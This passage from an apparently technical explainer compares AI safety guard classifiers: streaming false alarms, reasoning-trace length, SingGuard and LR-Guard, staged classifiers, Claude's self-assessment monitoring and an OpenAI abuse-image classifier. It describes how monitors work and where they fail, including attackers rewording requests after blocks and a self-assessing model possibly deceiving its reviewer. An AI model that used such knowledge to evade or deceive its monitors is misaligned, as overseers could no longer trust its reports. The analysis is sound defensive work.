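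At the same threshold, the guard also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. If 1% of a million answers were harmful, it would stop 9,500 harmful answers and interrupt about 282,000 harmless ones, or about 30 for each harmful answer it stopped.

Repeated checks are part of the reason, since the guard can raise a false alarm at every sentence. If a typical answer had ten sentences and the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of only 3.3% per check would produce the 28.5%. Keeping false alarms to 1% of ten-sentence answers would require a rate of about 0.1% per check. The errors aren't independent, because each check covers the same text as the last one plus a sentence, but a threshold that works for finished answers will still usually raise too many false alarms in streaming. Na chose the threshold behind the 28.5% for early interception and recommends a stricter one where false alarms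 matter more.

Streaming also reduces the direct guard's computational advantage. Suppose each of the 20 sentences has 25 tokens. If the direct guard rereads all the text so far after each sentence, without stored results from earlier checks, it reads 25 tokens, then 50, then 75, and so on, for a total of 5,250. A reasoning guard that waited until the end would read 500 tokens and write 238.

### Shorter traces

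The most obvious way to save computation is to generate shorter reasoning traces. The Eco version of GuardReasoner-VL shortens its traces by only 12% to 14%, from which Na calculates a speedup of about 1.1 times.

Na finds almost no correlation (−0.03) between the length of GuardReasoner-VL's traces and whether its verdicts are correct, and takes this as a sign that the tokens make little difference. But a guard may write longer traces for hard messages, where it is also more likely to be wrong. Extra reasoning could then help on each of these messages even if length and correctness are uncorrelated overall.

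Training on compressed traces saves much more. Sreedhar and colleagues' Llama guard did as well on standard tests with one-sentence traces as with full ones, but worse on custom policies. At the speed Na measured for GuardReasoner-VL, a one-sentence trace would take 0.6 seconds and a full one nearly 13. Operators of gpt-oss-safeguard can also shorten traces at run time by choosing low reasoning effort.

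### SingGuard decides whether to reason

Some guards write a trace only when they need one. *SingGuard* (2026), published in June by a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a guard for text and images with three modes:

- In fast mode, it gives a label and the category or rule that applies.
- In slow mode, it gives a provisional label, checks the content against each rule in the policy, and then gives a final answer.
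- In hybrid mode, it gives a provisional label and continues to the slow check only if it isn't confident enough.

If y₀ is the provisional label, its confidence is

s = P(y₀) ÷ [P(safe) + P(unsafe)]

and hybrid mode stops when s is at least a threshold τ. Suppose "unsafe" has a probability of 0.60, "safe" has 0.15, and other tokens share the rest. Then s is 0.80, and with τ at 0.90 the guard would go on to reason. If one message in ten went that far and each full check took 300 tokens, the average would be about 31 tokens per message (all these numbers are invented).

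SingGuard recommends slow mode for policies that change, risks that the guard has to infer, and cases that may need an audit. Hybrid mode might miss some of these because it uses the slow check only when the guard's confidence is below a threshold, and a guard can be confident for the wrong reason, even when an unfamiliar exception applies. For example, the forum post gives the address of Dana's bakery and says "Order at least a week ahead". A guard with a strong habit of flagging home addresses might be 99% sure that the post is unsafe and stop before reaching rule 2, which allows published business addresses.

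The developers also worried that, after the guard commits to a provisional label, its reasoning may simply defend it. Their training tries to prevent this. The guard first learns from about 2.5 million text examples and 600,000 multimodal ones, more than a million of them with traces. Reinforcement learning then scores only the final answer:

R = 0.8 × (correct safety label) + 0.2 × (correct category)

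They leave the first token out of this update, so training adjusts the reasoning and final answer without making the provisional label more or less likely. A trace that corrects a wrong label can therefore receive the full reward, but so can one that justifies a label that happened to be right. The provisional label also remains in the guard's context while it reasons. Forcing the opposite label and checking whether the final answer follows would show how much the label still influences that answer.

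In slow mode, SingGuard followed changing policies with 74.15% accuracy, compared with 64.65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model without SingGuard's training. The difference combines the effects of training and reasoning, so it doesn't show how much slow mode adds.

Fast mode can also handle long policies by checking many rules in parallel, keeping each rule separate while sharing the work of reading the content. Asking about one rule at a time greatly improved gpt-oss-safeguard's results on policies with exceptions, but took about 29 calls per conversation. Sharing the content across those checks could reduce the computation enough to make the method practical, although checking each rule in isolation may miss an exception stated in another.

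### LR-Guard reasons without writing

LR-Guard, which Islam and colleagues released in October 2026, reads 32 learned tokens instead of writing out arguments as ARBITER does. Reading them takes about as much compute as processing a slightly longer input. Like ARBITER, it then writes a winner, the verdict and any harmful phrases.

The table shows the times on an H100, a faster graphics card than Na's. The last column converts the batch times into hours of use.

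| | One prompt at a time | Batches of 50, per prompt | H100 hours per million prompts, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITER | 9.82 s | 0.664 s | 185 |
| LR-Guard | 0.51 s | 0.061 s | 17 |
| LR-Guard, writing out its reasoning every time | 2.80 s | 0.145 s | 40 |

LR-Guard is 19.4 times faster than ARBITER on single prompts and 10.9 times faster in batches. It reaches the winner after 0.07 seconds, and most of its time goes on the verdict and list of phrases. An operator who needed only the winner would get it 133 times faster than from ARBITER.

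Islam and colleagues list speedups of 8.9 to 12.9 times for three other families of guards with hidden reasoning, including CoLaGuard. Each figure is relative to the guard's own written-reasoning baseline, often on different hardware, so a high ratio may partly reflect a slow baseline.

When a moderator wants to read the reasoning, a second set of adapters writes it out. These adapters start from the stored results of LR-Guard's pass over the prompt and hidden tokens, and produce a safe hypothesis, an unsafe hypothesis and a deliberation. Writing out the reasoning adds about 2.3 seconds for a single prompt. If moderators asked for it on 1% of prompts, the average time would rise from 0.51 to 0.53 seconds.

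### Whether a reconstructed trace is the reason

LR-Guard writes the reconstructed text after the verdict and never feeds it back, so the text can't have caused the verdict and is an explanation, like ThinkGuard's critiques. It could still accurately describe the hidden reasoning that produced the verdict, and Islam and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence on whether it does.

In the first experiment, they replaced the internal activity at LR-Guard's hidden tokens with activity from another prompt of similar length. When the other prompt had the same correct label as the original, the guard became more confident in that label on average. When it had the opposite label, the guard's confidence in the original prompt's correct label generally fell. This is good evidence that the hidden tokens influence the verdict, and a similar substitution test would be useful for written traces.

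One annotator also compared the text of 100 reconstructions with what ARBITER had written about the same prompts. The safe hypothesis kept its meaning in 89 cases, the unsafe hypothesis in 95, the deliberation in 84, and all three in 72. The deliberation was consistent with LR-Guard's verdict in 85 cases, about the same rate as for ARBITER's own traces.

This second test measures how well LR-Guard copies its teacher, which the second set of adapters learned to do. A perfect score would mean that the text matched ARBITER's argument, which may not be how ARBITER reached its verdict. The adapters can also read the prompt, so they could write a plausible argument without using the hidden tokens.

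Combining the two tests would be more informative than either alone. An experimenter could swap in hidden activity from a prompt with the opposite label and then reconstruct the reasoning. If the verdict and the text both changed, the text would probably reflect something that affected the verdict. If the verdict changed but the text still supported the old one, the text would be coming from the prompt.

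Until someone runs such a test, a moderator should treat the reconstruction as a suggested argument about the message. It can help the moderator see both readings, but it doesn't establish why the guard flagged the prompt. In the 15 cases where the deliberation disagreed with the verdict, it would also mislead the moderator.

### Passing on the uncertain cases

Reasoning is of little use on messages that a guard would judge correctly without it. If traces of 238 tokens raise accuracy by one percentage point, the guard generates 23,800 reasoning tokens for each additional correct verdict. If they raise it by 14.8 points, as reasoning did for Chegini and colleagues' trained guard on OpenAI Moderation, it generates about 1,600. An operator can therefore gain a lot by choosing carefully which messages the guard reasons about.

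In a staged system, a direct guard handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a reasoning guard or a person. The direct guard's score must therefore reflect its uncertainty. ResponseGuard's confidence differs from its accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points, or 1.5 after temperature scaling. GuardReasoner-VL would make a poor first stage even if it were fast, because nearly all its scores are 0 or 1.

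Na tested the first half of such a system by having ResponseGuard decline the half of the cases it was least confident about.

| | Error on all cases | Error on the half it kept |
|---|---|---|
| All content | 17.2% | 5.5% |
| Text | 15.3% | 4.1% |
| Images | 20.1% | 8.4% |

These figures leave out what happens to the other half. For the overall error to be 17.2%, ResponseGuard's error on the cases it declined must be about 28.9%. If e is the second stage's error on those cases, the whole system's error is

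0.5 × 5.5% + 0.5 × e

A second stage that was wrong 10% of the time would reduce the total error rate to 7.8%, but one that was wrong 28.9% of the time would leave it at 17.2% despite the extra computation.

Na didn't run GuardReasoner-VL on the declined cases, so its value as a second stage is unknown. Its overall scores on text are close to ResponseGuard's, so it may also be unreliable on the same messages. Some of them probably have disputed labels, which neither more reasoning nor careful human review can settle. It might do better on images, since it outscored ResponseGuard on image prompts.

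Deferring half the cases also takes a lot of time. The direct guard spends 0.07 seconds on every case, and each deferred case takes another 10.12 seconds, so the average is 5.1 seconds when half the cases are deferred and 1.1 seconds when a tenth are. If people reviewed the deferred cases, a service with a million messages a day would need them to review 500,000 a day when half are deferred.

Na suggests dividing the work by type of content instead. A reasoning guard could examine the user's prompt once, when its intent is ambiguous, while a direct guard checks the reply as it streams. A separate step could write explanations only for blocks that someone wants to audit. The streaming guard could also have a second stage, in which the system pauses a flagged reply while a slower guard checks it. Some harmless replies that are now cut off would then only be delayed.

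### Staged classifiers at Anthropic

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* work in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange with the chatbot and sends only suspicious exchanges, rather than uncertain ones, to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal.

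As a hypothetical example, suppose the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and flags 10% of harmless ones, and the second stage confirms 95% of the true alarms and clears 95% of the false ones. The system would catch 93.1% of harmful exchanges with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and the second stage, which takes more compute, would run on only about a tenth of the traffic. The weakness of this arrangement is that the second stage never receives the 2% of harmful exchanges that the first stage missed, regardless of the first stage's confidence in them.

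*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the staged system was about as robust as an earlier classifier while using 5.4 times less computation, though newer models and other engineering contributed to that reduction. To reduce computation further, the developers trained linear probes on the chatbot's internal activity. Combining these probes with separate classifiers improved detection. Staging reduces computation by using a strong classifier selectively, which doesn't require the second stage to write a reasoning trace.

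### Self-assessment after the reply

Anthropic also has Claude, its chatbot, assess its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking Claude how safe the conversation is (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). The output is much like that of a separate safety guard, although Claude is judging its own exchange. It covers whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, a priority for human review and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

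The conversation is already in Claude's cache, so it doesn't have to be processed again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, reports about ten tokens of output and less than 2% added computation. It compares this with separate safety models, which process everything again and in some cases use almost a quarter of a system's computing power.

At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for any misuse it missed. They also can't be compared directly with the 40% recall of Chegini and colleagues' guard without reasoning, because that guard was a far smaller model and was tested on public test sets.

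Zhang and colleagues list the explanation after the label and priority. If Claude writes the fields in that order, the explanation can't have produced the label, but the list alone doesn't establish the order. If the average output is only about ten tokens, most assessments probably contain little or no explanation, since a one-sentence explanation would usually take more than that. For most conversations, then, self-assessment seems to be a direct judgment from a very capable model.

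Model capability appears to matter a great deal. According to 凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝* (2026), recall at a 1% false-positive rate was about 16% for the smallest of four models, 44% and 53% for the next two, and 96% for the largest. None of the comparisons of the same base model with and without reasoning showed a difference nearly as large. An operator who already runs a large model may therefore gain more from a short verdict by that model than from a long reasoning trace by a small guard model.

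Anthropic uses the assessments for later review, not for blocking replies. In a test with 24 prohibited tasks, blocking immediately reduced attackers' success only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what had triggered the block and reword their requests. Silent monitoring flagged 21 of the 24 attempts. Each night, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with repeated high-risk flags to a safety team. Grouping also makes single false alarms matter less.

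Reasoning also suits later review, because nobody is waiting for the answer. The only drawback of a ten-second trace would be the compute it uses, and the nightly grouping has already reduced the number of conversations to examine.

A model that deceived the user in its reply might also deceive the reviewer when it assesses that reply. A separate guard avoids this weakness. The self-assessing model also learned to assess conversations from a stronger model, so it may have inherited that model's blind spots.

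### A classifier for child abuse images

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a classifier for child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images, that vetted organisations can use for free. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that the classifier gives each image a score to guide human reviewers. The published accounts mention no written reasoning, so it probably scores images directly, without reasoning first.

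Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100. The share of flags that are correct would rise from 10% to 19%, which fits OpenAI's statement that it roughly doubled.

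Early users reported mixed but encouraging results. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were abuse material not seen before. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure different things, because a company may have reasons not to ban an account even when a flag is correct.

The classifier's results show that a score can save reviewers a great deal of work, but OpenAI compared the classifier with an older tool, not a reasoning guard, so the results don't show whether reasoning would help. Still, the task suits a direct classifier because the definition of the material is fairly stable, people review the flags, and each organisation can use the graded score to choose how many images to review.

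OpenAI uses reasoning where the rules change more often. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes how Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, lets the company update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. New models often launch with stricter policies and more computing power for applying them. Labelled examples of how people misuse a new model are also likely to be scarcest at launch.
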